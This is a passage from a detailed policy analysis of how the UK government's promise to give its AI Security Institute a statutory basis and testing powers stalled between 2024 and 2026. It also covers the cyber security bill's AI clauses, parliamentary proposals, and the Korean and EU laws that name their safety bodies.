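Labour's first version of the plan gave the institute a fairly small part. In February 2024, when the party was in opposition, its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, proposed replacing the companies' voluntary testing agreement with a statutory code. According to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*, companies would have to tell the government when they planned to develop a system above a certain level of capability, and would have to run safety tests themselves with "independent oversight". The law would also make them share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Neither article describes giving the institute a legal existence of its own or a right to examine a model.

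Kyle made a similar promise at London Tech Week, which Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* dates to June. After describing the voluntary codes on AI, he said that Labour would "put it on a statutory footing" and make developers release their safety data. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, later quoted the remark in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill* (2025) as support for putting the institute on a statutory footing. Kyle did come to support that, but in June he was evidently referring to the voluntary arrangements.

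In its manifesto for the July election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Computer Weekly quoted it. That sentence doesn't mention the institute either.

The first King's Speech after Labour won was more cautious. The government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, whereas on workers' rights it said it "will legislate". The official text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), names an Employment Rights Bill and an English Devolution Bill in brackets, but no AI bill.

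Osborne Clarke's *What did the UK King's Speech contain for business?* found only two mentions of AI in the briefing notes. The law firm inferred that the legislation wasn't ready or that ministers wanted to consult again, though it noted that officials had been working on a draft for some time. On 26 July Kyle, now technology secretary, said a consultation would follow "shortly".

### The two-part bill

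Kyle gave his fullest account of the bill on 6 November 2024, the day after Donald Trump won the American election. According to the report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, he told a Financial Times conference that the bill would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding. It would also turn the institute from a directorate of his department into an arm's-length body, which carries out government functions with some independence from ministers. He said this would give the institute "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens".

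The first part was about powers over companies. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had agreed to let governments test their models before release. If Parliament made that agreement binding, companies would have to hand over models, which goes well beyond sharing their own test results.

The second part of the bill concerned the institute itself, which was to become an "arm's-length body". That term is loose and includes executive agencies, which remain legally part of a department and which ministers can create without an Act. Kyle said that legislation would make the change, so he presumably wanted something closer to UK Research and Innovation, which has its own Act. Parliament could have enacted either part of the bill without the other.

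Kyle wanted to keep the bill small. Computing reported that he had told technology firms it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one that collects provisions on every related subject. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, described the same two aims in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* and expected even this to be a complex task.

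In early December Kyle told MPs that the law would not impose stricter conditions on safety testing than the voluntary framework did (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). Such a law could still make a difference, because a company can walk away from a voluntary agreement when a test becomes inconvenient or a rival is about to release a better model.

He was less clear about the date. In the Slashdot excerpt, he promised to present the bill to MPs during the current parliament, which could last until 2029. Tech Monitor reported that he meant the current parliamentary session, a much earlier deadline. Both reported that he planned to legislate within the next year.

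### The reply to the Commons science committee

In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to keep letting the institute recruit the people it needed, and to name any models the institute had been unable to access and explain why. The committee published the government's reply on 10 January 2025 as its *1st Special Report* (2025). According to Whittaker's point-by-point summary, *Governance of AI*, ministers said that many details of the institute's work with developers were commercially sensitive. That left MPs unable to check Kyle's claim that the voluntary code was "working".

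The government also said that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, to strengthen its "role leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers" and in international coordination, as quoted in Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. The word "voluntary" makes it unlikely that this included powers of compulsion, and ministers seem to have meant a legal existence and a mission. They promised binding rules separately, in "highly targeted" legislation on the companies developing the most powerful models. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) noted that a consultation on these rules was due shortly. The published summaries don't explain who would enforce the rules, or how much collaboration would remain voluntary once companies had to comply.

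Three days later ministers made their clearest promise, in response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the government adviser Matt Clifford. He had asked them to keep supporting the institute and expand its research. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), they agreed and added that the government "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body". This promised the institute a legal existence, but its money would still come from the government's periodic spending reviews. The recommendation's listed delivery date was spring 2025.

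The language weakened almost at once. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP on 15 January, Clark (2025) said the proposals would put the institute on a "permanent footing". The previous Conservative government had used the same phrase in November 2023, when it set up the institute without an Act.

On 3 February Kyle (2025), in *The Government response to the Call for Views*, told Parliament only that legislation would "strengthen the role" of the institute. In November he had described the binding rules as based on agreements about testing, but now he referred to commitments companies had made at the 2024 Seoul summit to develop and deploy their systems responsibly. A law based on those commitments could regulate how companies manage risks without giving government testers access to models. The change may have been loose drafting, since the statement was mainly about cyber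 security, but the promise of access was never very firm.

### A new name and a later date

On 14 February 2025 Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of his department. He had also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

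In a written statement to MPs the same day, Kyle (2025) argued that the new name better described what the team had always done. This was partly true, since the founding document had already put cyber and biological risks near the centre of its work. He still warned of larger dangers, saying in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. But he did not mention legislation in the letter or the statement, although the government had promised the institute a legal basis six weeks earlier.

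That week the Guardian reported that ministers had put the bill off until at least the summer. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, which summarised the Guardian's report, said the bill would have required companies to provide models to the institute for testing. The Guardian's anonymous sources disagreed about how far work on the bill had got. A senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". Another said that a bill had been ready before Christmas and that ministers were reluctant to introduce it.

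Both could be right if officials had written a draft that ministers hadn't agreed on. Without a published text, it is impossible to tell whether the draft gave the institute its own board, protected its director or addressed its budget.

In March Onwurah said publicly that she was worried. She had thought the bill was "coming soon", according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025). Her committee had asked Patrick Vallance, the science minister, whether the bill had not appeared because the American vice president, JD Vance, and Elon Musk had criticised European regulation. A spokesperson for the department said it was still refining its proposals and would consult "in due course".

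In June the Guardian reported that Kyle wanted a broader bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next parliamentary session. Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading considerations for general counsel*, a guide for company lawyers, links to a report that the bill would be delayed until at least 2026, citing concerns about copyright and oversight. Kyle had broken his promise to avoid a "Christmas tree bill" with other issues added to it, and the institute's legal basis would have to wait while ministers settled the separate argument over copyright.

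Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025. Olney urged her to revive the bill and pointed out that Vallance had recently repeated, word for word, Kyle's July 2024 commitment to AI legislation.

### What ministers stopped mentioning

The table follows the wording from the November 2024 conference to the government's progress report in January 2026.

| Date | Occasion | Legal position of the institute | Binding rules on developers |
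|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2024 | Kyle at the Financial Times conference | Arm's-length body | Existing testing agreements become law |
| 10 January 2025 | Reply to the science committee | "Statutory footing" | Promised, after a consultation |
| 13 January 2025 | Response to the Action Plan | "Statutory body" | Consultation on a law about critical risks |
| 15 January 2025 | Written answer on AI legislation | "Permanent footing" | Promised |
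| 3 February 2025 | Kyle's statement on cyber security | A stronger role | Promised |
| 18 July 2025 | Written answer on statutory powers for the institute | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 28 October 2025 | Written answer on binding functions for the institute | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 29 January 2026 | Safety section of the progress report | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

In her July answer on statutory powers, Clark did not mention the institute. She cited the Action Plan in support of regulating most AI "at the point of use", meaning that existing regulators deal with AI used in the fields they oversee, such as medicine or finance. Six months earlier, ministers had promised a statutory body in their response to the same plan.

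In October a member of the Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the institute was committed to "rigorous, scientific research" and that existing regulators should handle most AI systems. In December the AI minister, Narayan, described the institute's role as building an evidence base on the risks (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

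None of these answers strictly contradicts the original promise. In January 2025, ministers also believed that existing regulators should oversee most uses of AI, but they planned an exception for the few companies building the most powerful models. By the autumn, they still said that existing regulators should oversee "most" uses, but no longer said what would happen to the rest.

Meanwhile, the institute was growing without an Act. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published in January, reports that ministers had given the institute £240 million in the 2025 spending review. The institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 advanced models. Ministers counted 38 of the plan's 50 actions as complete. The report's section on safety did not mention their intention to make the institute a statutory body.

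### The King's Speech of May 2026

The next King's Speech contained no AI bill. Ministers instead announced a regulating for growth bill, which would let businesses test new products in "sandboxes", controlled trials in which the government can relax some rules. On 20 May, Narayan told the Commons that the government was making sure companies developed AI responsibly through the institute, a growing industry of firms that check AI systems, and regulation at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

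In a House of Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Lord Watson, a Labour peer, asked why the government had dropped its promise of binding rules on the most powerful models. He said regulating AI at the point of use left a gap, because some of the most serious risks arise while a company is developing a model. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the promise "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation".

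Lloyd did not answer this in her main speech. Lord Harper, a Conservative, then asked why the government had given up its commitment to legislate across all sectors. Neither Labour's manifesto nor the 2024 King's Speech had promised such legislation. Without disputing his premise, Lloyd replied that AI has many uses, that regulators understand their own sectors, and that existing laws such as the Online Safety Act already cover some AI.

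Those are decent reasons for not having one AI regulator for hospitals, banks and schools, but they do not explain why the government no longer wanted rules for a handful of developers, whose models people can use in all three.

### Why the bill never came

The best-known explanation is that ministers did not want to annoy the Trump administration. It rests largely on the Guardian's anonymous Labour sources and the timing. Vance had criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. Onwurah suspected the same motive, but she was asking whether it was true and had no inside knowledge.

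Pressure from Washington, or fear of it, may well have stopped a bill in February 2025, but it doesn't explain why ministers had produced nothing before then. The consultation that Kyle promised in July 2024 had not appeared by the US election that November. He described the two-part bill the day after the vote, though he may have prepared his remarks before the result, and ministers were still promising binding rules two weeks after Trump took office.

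The on-the-record evidence is stronger for growth policy as an explanation. Even when ministers were promising legislation in January 2025, they said one of its purposes was to "help kickstart growth". The department's March statement promised proposals that would encourage investment, and in 2026 the government chose a bill to make regulation lighter. One of the Guardian's anonymous sources also said ministers feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies.

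The economic case against a narrow bill was not very strong. Jackson cites a Microsoft report that put the cost of a five-year delay in adopting AI at more than £150 billion. But a duty on a few developers, no stricter than what they had already agreed to, seems unlikely to cause such a delay. A more realistic worry is that a company would expand elsewhere or release its models later in Britain.

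Copyright probably prolonged the delay but did not start it. The dispute is about whether developers may train AI on books, music and journalism without the owners' permission. The two-part bill of 2024 did not cover it. Once Kyle wanted to include it, safety legislation had to wait for an agreement between AI companies and the creative industries. Even a narrow bill would have been risky, since peers who cared about copyright could have tried to amend it. They were still complaining about copyright in the June 2026 debate.

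Ministers may also have worried that AI would change faster than they could write a law. Kyle told MPs in December 2024 that any legislation would be broad, to avoid "over-regulation". Harper, who supported a short law on principles, warned the Lords against repeating the Online Safety Act and "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time". But nobody in government has publicly given this as the reason for dropping the bill, so it is mostly an inference. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a flexible regulator working from broad principles, which could keep up with AI by updating its detailed requirements without a new Act.

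These are mainly reasons not to impose duties on developers, and they give little reason to leave the institute without a legal existence. An Act that established it and gave it a general mission would have imposed no duties on American companies and would not have needed rewriting for each new model. Ministers had put the institute's legal basis in the same bill as rules for developers, and they dropped both when they lost interest in the rules. Something similar happened to the American centre when its sponsors tied it to limits on state laws, though they later gave it a separate bill.

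The institute's success probably made the delay easier to justify too. Lloyd told the Lords that the institute had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. A minister with a crowded timetable could therefore reasonably doubt that a new law was urgent.

### Pressure from Parliament and two bills from the Lords

By June 2026 more than 100 members of both Houses had joined a campaign by ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants binding regulation of the most powerful models. Clement-Jones cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, that found 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. That finding does not show that the public wants the government's AI safety institute to become the regulator.

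The parliamentarians disagreed on a remedy. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, asked the government to require tests before release, as she said the United States had just done, but testing under the American order of 2 June is in fact voluntary. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission like the one that examined human embryology in the 1980s. Lord Young of Acton opposed more regulation and argued that Anthropic had given its Mythos model to the institute because companies already have a commercial reason to care about safety. That incentive depends on a company wanting to be seen as careful, so it offers little protection against one that doesn't.

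The best-known bill was a private member's bill on AI regulation from Lord Holmes, the Conservative who had called the debate. He introduced it in 2023 and later reintroduced it, though Lewis Silkin, in *UK government expected to delay AI Bill to align with the US* (2025), thought it unlikely to become law. According to Chambers, the bill would, among other things, make companies appoint AI officers and include them in company reporting, and set up a long programme of public engagement.

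Neither proposal would establish the institute in law or let it demand a model. Holmes wants common principles for AI across the economy and labelling to help protect creative work. He did not mention the institute when he opened the June debate, so his bill would probably have done little for it. Supporters of a statutory institute could have tried to amend the bill to create one, but they would still have needed the government's help to get the bill through the Commons.

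Lord Tarassenko, who belongs to no party, had proposed a bill to make the institute an independent statutory body that would test advanced models before and after release and advise the government and Parliament. He thought a future government that shared Trump's view of AI could close the present institute overnight. In his summary of the bill, he did not say that companies would have to cooperate.

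Peers draw lots to introduce private members' bills early in a session, and Tarassenko's bill was not drawn. He asked the government to find time for the idea. Lloyd said she "heartily" agreed with him about the institute's value and promised to fund it, but in her main reply she did not take up his proposal to put it into law.

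## Britain's debate over testing powers since July 2026

The UK institute can test new AI models only with their developers' permission. In September 2026 it disclosed that it could not get access to one of the most advanced American models, and news reports said the White House wanted to withhold other models from the institute too. MPs and peers spent the autumn debating who in Britain should have a legal right to test models. Andy Burnham's government, in office since July, responded with a clause in a cyber security bill.

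### The loss and return of access

On 8 July, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, told the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Narayan didn't dispute this. He replied with a long-term plan to make Britain less dependent on foreign technology by securing enough chips, buying from more suppliers and developing a few critical technologies at home. Byrne was asking about the economy, so he may have meant access for British businesses rather than for the institute's testers.

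The institute's own difficulty getting access to models became public in September, when it published a letter about Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Press reports that month said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them.

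On 12 October Narayan announced in a speech at Imperial College London that the institute was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Ministers and the institute have confirmed only part of these events. The institute confirmed that it lacked Mythos 5.1, and Narayan confirmed the tests of Argon. The account of the White House's request comes from press reports. Infosecurity Magazine stated as fact that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States, but British ministers have not confirmed that the institute lost access more widely.

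It is also unclear how much access the institute regained. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reported that the institute was again receiving major American models before their release. But Narayan did not list them all, and the one he named came from Google, while the reported request went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute may have received Mythos 5.1 by then or may still have been waiting for it.

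Narayan acknowledged that the arrangement might not last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was confident that the institute could test the latest models but credited this to recent conversations, apparently with the Americans. If so, British testing depends on the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'.

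### Could an Act have forced Anthropic to share the model?

Firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, which puts them "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). That overstates the legal limits, because Parliament can regulate what foreign companies do in Britain, and the Online Safety Act already covers foreign websites with British users. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

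Parliament could therefore pass an Act that stopped companies from selling an advanced model in Britain until the institute had tested it. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, similarly suggested in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that ministers consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

A rule like that would work on a company that wanted British customers for its new model. It would have done little about Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic kept the model in the United States, because the company could have complied by not releasing it in Britain. The institute would then have learned nothing about a model that someone could still steal, or use to attack British computers from abroad.

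Parliament could go further and require any company that does business in Britain to submit all its advanced models for testing, including unreleased ones. This would be hard to enforce because British inspectors cannot enter an American data centre. Ministers would have to threaten the company's British business with fines or a ban on its existing products. But a ban would also hurt British users, including the government, which has used advanced models to find more than 1,000 weaknesses in its own computer systems. Anthropic might therefore reasonably doubt that ministers would impose one.

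Some AI models already reach Britain late. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Smith blames "regulatory friction", and a testing requirement might well make the delays worse. But Britain has no general AI law, so its 7% must have some other cause.

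The American government could also forbid the company to share the model, perhaps with export restrictions like those that affected Anthropic in June. If such a ban conflicted with a British duty to hand over the model, an American developer would almost certainly obey the ban, however Britain drafted its law.

The press reports, however, describe the White House asking companies to withhold models, not ordering them to. Under an Act, a company that wanted to keep working with the institute could have replied that British law left it no choice. An Act might therefore have helped in September if the White House had only made a request and Anthropic was looking for a reason to refuse it.

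Ministers have cited the limits of British law in other debates about AI. In March 2026 Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, opposed new offences for supplying dangerous chatbots, partly because they would apply only to companies based in Britain, de Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. Peers voted for the offences anyway, by 203 to 148.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

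The government chose to act through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The bill updates 2018 rules that make operators of essential services, such as power, water and hospitals, protect their computer systems, and ministers did not design it as an AI law. In February 2026, a minister resisted Commons amendments on AI by calling the bill "technology-agnostic", and said the government was dealing with AI risks partly through the institute (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). In the Lords on 14 July, the minister still defended the rules' narrow scope: "We regulate only where we must" (Westminster Brief).

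Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the Hugging Face attack, which came to light later that month, is widely seen as the reason the bill now covers AI agents.

Some peers wanted to use the bill to give the institute legal powers. Lord Tarassenko, who had failed to get a place for his own bill on the institute, proposed three amendments about its statutory powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists a proposed clause headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". Judging by its heading, the clause would have made the institute much more like a regulator, although the institute's founding document said it was not one.

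Baroness Kidron proposed a smaller role for the institute. Her amendment, on the UK Parliament's list of 21 August, would have let the institute or the Information Commission determine that a digital service posed a risk to public safety, apparently to stop small companies from relying on an exemption if their services were dangerous. The amendment would have named the institute in an Act and attached a legal consequence to its technical judgement, but it would not have given the institute a right to see anyone's model.

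Ministers tabled their own AI clause on 19 October. Published accounts disagree about how much power it would give them.

The government's stated purpose was to find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. After consulting industry, ministers would settle the details in secondary legislation, meaning rules they make under an Act. Miller, who works for a security company, also describes a limited power, under which the government could gather information when an incident resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Companies could choose whether to report incidents they narrowly avoided.

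Smith read the same proposal as a power to regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. The government would have wide discretion to inspect them, test their systems and make them run their own tests, and could sanction any that refused. A foreign developer could be covered by the bill as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company or data centre used its model.

Both accounts could be partly right. If the clause lets ministers write most of the rules later, its wording could allow much more than they say they intend. But the narrower account is the better guide to their plans, because it fits how they presented the clause and their reluctance over the previous two years to put new duties on developers.

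But even ministers seemed unsure what the clause would cover. When Chi Onwurah asked for an example during the Commons debate, the minister said he might have to write to her, Miller reported.

On either reading, the government would hold the power, and the institute would have no independent right to use it. Because the institute's staff work for ministers, a minister could still ask them to examine a model under the new power, but could equally ask the National Cyber Security Centre or a private contractor.

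Timing is a bigger problem for anyone who wants the institute to test models before release, because a power to gather information after an incident comes too late. Even on Smith's reading, a model's link to Britain is its use by a British company, and no British company was using Mythos 5.1. Ministers might argue that a developer whose older models were critical to British services must also give access to its new ones, but that would stretch a bill about the security of essential services. The bill is also a poor fit for the institute's work on biological and chemical weapons, which has little to do with protecting computer networks.

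### Reaching foreign suppliers through their customers

Another set of government amendments deals with the problem of jurisdiction more directly. Baroness Lloyd, for the government, proposed "vendor-related directions" at the bill's committee stage in the Lords. They would work like this:

- Ministers would first specify, in regulations that both Houses had to approve, which organisations could receive a direction. These could include operators of essential services.
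- A minister would have to consider that an organisation's use of a supplier's product could create a risk to national security, and that a direction was necessary and proportionate.
- The minister could then order the organisation to stop using the product, remove it or change how it ran its systems.
- The minister would normally have to consult the supplier and the customer first, but could skip this if it would harm national security, and could order them to keep the direction secret.

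The order would bind the British customer, such as a hospital, which is under British jurisdiction whether its supplier is in London or California.

Lloyd did not write these amendments specifically for AI, though an AI model used in a power company's network could presumably count as a product or service. The amendments would give ministers some leverage over a developer that refused to cooperate, but refusal alone would not be enough, because ministers would have to identify a risk to national security. They could then keep the model out of a power station, but could not make the developer hand it over for testing.

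Peers also proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened essential services, national security or human life. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office rejected these powers, telling the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking a system in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. This is true of models running abroad, but it is a less convincing reason not to have emergency powers over data centres in Britain.

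The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. It began in the Commons, and UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows it reached the Lords on 17 June. Smith expected peers to debate the new AI clause on 26 October, a week after ministers tabled it, and complained that this would probably be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. MPs did debate the bill in late November. A few days later, Burnham's office still said the government would pass it, and promised another amendment committing ministers to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

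### The select committees' alternative

On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator. Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to match the department it oversees, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. That report is more directly about advanced models.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. These include the lack of statutory powers to access models, compulsory incident reporting, independent checks on developers' safety claims, and any power to stop the release of a dangerous model. The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. Voluntary cooperation also does not settle what happens when the institute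 thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

Developers had assured the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the committee heard that companies use different safety thresholds and that each decides whether its own models pass. Former employees described commercial pressures and contracts that discouraged staff from raising concerns.

The committee wants the government to bring in an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL, it would divide the work like this:

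- Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk is acceptable.
- The institute would give them technical evidence.
- A new regulator would enforce the rules. It could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training or testing, block a release and suspend a service already in use.

Developers of high-risk systems would have to give "independent evaluators" meaningful access to them and have them reassessed after any major change. SCL's summary doesn't specify whether the evaluators would be the institute's staff, private firms or both. If most were private, Britain would have a legal right to have models tested without necessarily improving the government's own ability to test them. The June draft of the American AI act had the same weakness.

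These duties would apply during development as well as after release, which would address Lord Watson's complaint that existing regulators step in too late. They would also be the hardest to enforce against a company that trains its models in California. The committee therefore wanted ministers to work on international rules too, without delaying action at home while they waited for a treaty. It asked them to publish their aims for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 within three months, and wanted these to include cooperation on access to models.

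According to SCL, the committee wants enforceable rules and a separate regulator to complement the institute's expertise, but does not ask for the institute to become a statutory body. Parliament could therefore create the regulator in an Act and leave the institute as it is, which would not fulfil the promise of a statutory institute.

Byrne's committee had its own reason to want the institute to be more directly accountable to Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote. An Act could make the institute report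 to Parliament every year, though that would not guarantee faster replies to committees.

In September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a more radical proposal, a private member's bill drafted by ControlAI that would ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq, the bill defines superintelligence by its ability to seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around human authorities. It would also provide for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building such a system. Somebody would have to judge when a model was getting close to superintelligence, and the institute is better prepared to do that than any other British public body. The bill will probably not pass, because it is a private member's bill.

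### What is left of the 2024 promise

Burnham's ministers have become more willing to talk about legislation, but they have not renewed the promise to put the institute on a statutory footing. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He denied writing to Cabinet colleagues the previous week about AI regulation, and enclosed a newspaper article he had written on the government's approach.

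He sounded firmer at Imperial College in October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The press release for the speech was more cautious. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) says the government would "explore" strengthening the cyber bill and look at how companies could report near misses.

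Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also suspected that any duty to report incidents might fall on victims, such as hospitals, instead of the companies whose models caused the incidents. Ministers tabled their clause a week later, so her complaint about new powers is now partly out of date. Her point about developers' duties still holds if the clause is as narrow as Miller describes.

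On 30 November, Burnham gave his fullest statement on AI to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency. Under the compact, humans would keep control of AI systems, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check how developers manage risks.

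He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's help to other countries. He asked companies to be open with the institute and offered to have it evaluate their models, but did not propose making evaluation compulsory. The Budget had provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street did not say how much of that would go to the institute. The only law it promised to pass was the cyber bill.

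Burnham wants other governments to agree that independent experts should be able to check what developers are doing, but he has not proposed a British law that would guarantee this. He may think that a domestic law would achieve little against American companies, or that it would annoy the White House before a negotiation. These are reasonable concerns about giving the institute powers over developers but, as in 2025, they don't apply to establishing it in law.

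The 2024 promise has not become law, and hardly anyone in government still seems to talk as if it will. Ministers do not appear to have formally withdrawn it, but the promise of a "statutory body" dates from January 2025, and neither Narayan's autumn statements nor Burnham's in November repeated it. The next obvious occasion for the government to say whether it still intends to keep the promise is its formal reply to *Guardrails for growth*, which would normally come within two months.

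The institute has worked from the Cabinet Office since July. Narayan works both there and in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which Byrne's committee scrutinises. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport is in charge of the cyber bill. Being in the Cabinet Office puts the institute close to the prime minister. Its staff briefed him on the growing risks of AI in a letter, which he then asked them to publish, though he could have asked them not to.

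## South Korea and the European Union, where the law names the body

South Korea and the European Union both have AI laws that name the government's AI safety body. The Korean AI Basic Act has an article about the country's AI Safety Institute but gives the institute no powers over companies. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, strong powers over the developers of advanced models and requires the Commission to use its AI Office for the work. In both places, officials set up the body before legislators named it in law.

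### Article 12 of the Korean Act

The South Korean government opened its institute on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, just south of Seoul. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the institute followed up on the AI summit held in Seoul that May and was meant to lead the country's research on risks such as misuse and loss of control. Its first director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and would make sure Korean AI companies faced no obstacles abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Institute Director*.

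The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, on 26 December, merging 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It took effect on 22 January 2026. The institute was already open when the Assembly voted, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says that the Act provides "the legal foundation" for its operations. The introduction to the translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), says less accurately that the law "establishes" the institute.

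Article 12 places the institute under the science ministry. The minister "may" establish it, according to the Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), an English summary on a Vietnamese legal website. The institute's purpose is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks. The summary lists six activities:

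- identifying and analysing risks;
- policy research;
- studying standards and methods for assessing safety;
- research on safety technology and standardisation;
- international exchange and cooperation;
- supporting the safe operation of AI systems.

The government "may" also fund the institute. So although the Act names the institute and describes its work, a minister could probably close it, or the government could probably give it no money, without breaking the law. Section 278h-1 gives NIST's director similar discretion.

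Under Article 11, the same minister "may" designate an AI Policy Center to support the government's AI plans, but is not required to. By July 2026 the ministry had not set one up, according to Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The safety institute exists because the ministry wanted it and opened it without a law.

None of the six activities involves compelling a company to do anything. Article 40 of the Act contains a power to demand data and carry out inspections, but the minister is responsible for enforcement. Another article covers delegating authority and entrusting tasks, according to the contents list published by KLRI (2026), a Korean legal research institute. The minister may therefore be able to pass some of this work to the safety institute, but the institute couldn't require the minister to do so.

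*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, proposes that the Assembly amend Article 12 to authorise the institute to test AI systems already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. These powers would replace the Act's special safety duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which ITIF considers a poor predictor of risk. The institute's website already lists safety assessments among its work, but the amendment would give it clearer authority to test systems after release. A company could still refuse access unless the Assembly added a duty to cooperate.

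Even the minister's powers are fairly weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which Lee thinks most medium-sized and large companies would hardly notice. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Six evaluators

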